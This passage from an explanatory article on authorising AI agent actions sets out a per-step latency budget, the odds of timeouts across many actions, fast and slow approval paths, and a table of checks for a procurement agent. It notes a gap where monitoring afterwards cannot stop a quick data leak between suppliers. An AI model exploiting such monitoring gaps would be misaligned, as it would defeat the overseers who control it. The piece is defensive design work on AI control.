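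| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Confirm the identity of the responsible person | 80 ms |
| Evaluate the policies | 120 ms |
| Compare the agent's recent behaviour with its usual behaviour | 150 ms |
| Issue a token for this action | 80 ms |
| Verify the token and write the log | 70 ms |
| Total | 500 ms |

This budget leaves out the time the model takes to reason and the 250 milliseconds that Goujon allows for testing the plan in a sandbox. With those, a simple action would take one or two seconds. Twenty authorisations in a row could add as much as ten seconds to a task, which is acceptable for processing an invoice but not for answering customers by phone.

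The target applies to 95 percent of requests, and the system refuses any request that takes longer. If a system only just met the target and the delays were independent, a 20-action task would avoid a timeout about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). Retrying would let many of the interrupted tasks finish, but a company should set the cutoff well above the usual delay or authorise low-risk actions in advance.

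An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly argues that agents shouldn't wait for a central decision before every step, because delays accumulate, a failure at the centre stops everything, and staff may bypass controls that make the system too slow. The article recommends "fast paths" for routine steps within limits set beforehand and "slow paths" for steps that are hard to reverse, involve sensitive data or affect outsiders. Software would monitor both and tighten an agent's limits if its behaviour began to drift.

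O'Reilly gives no measurements. Its argument about delay is weak for simple rules, which run much faster than the model, but stronger for checks that use another model, a sandbox or a person. Monitoring afterwards also can't prevent a violation that finishes in seconds, such as reading supplier A's price and emailing it to supplier B.

For that reason, even routine actions should pass a quick local check that records what the agent has read. The slower checks can then apply to the few actions that need them:

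| Action by the procurement agent | Check before the action | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice or contract | Local rule, then a label on the task if the data is confidential or untrusted | Look for unusual patterns |
| Add a ledger entry | Local rule and a known compensating action | Compare the entry with the invoice |
| Email a supplier | Local rule and a check of what the agent has read | Review a sample |
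| Pay a known supplier up to $10,000 | Full authorisation and matching order and delivery records | Compare the payment with the bank statement |
| Pay more, or pay a new account | Full authorisation and a person's approval | Compare the payment with the bank statement |
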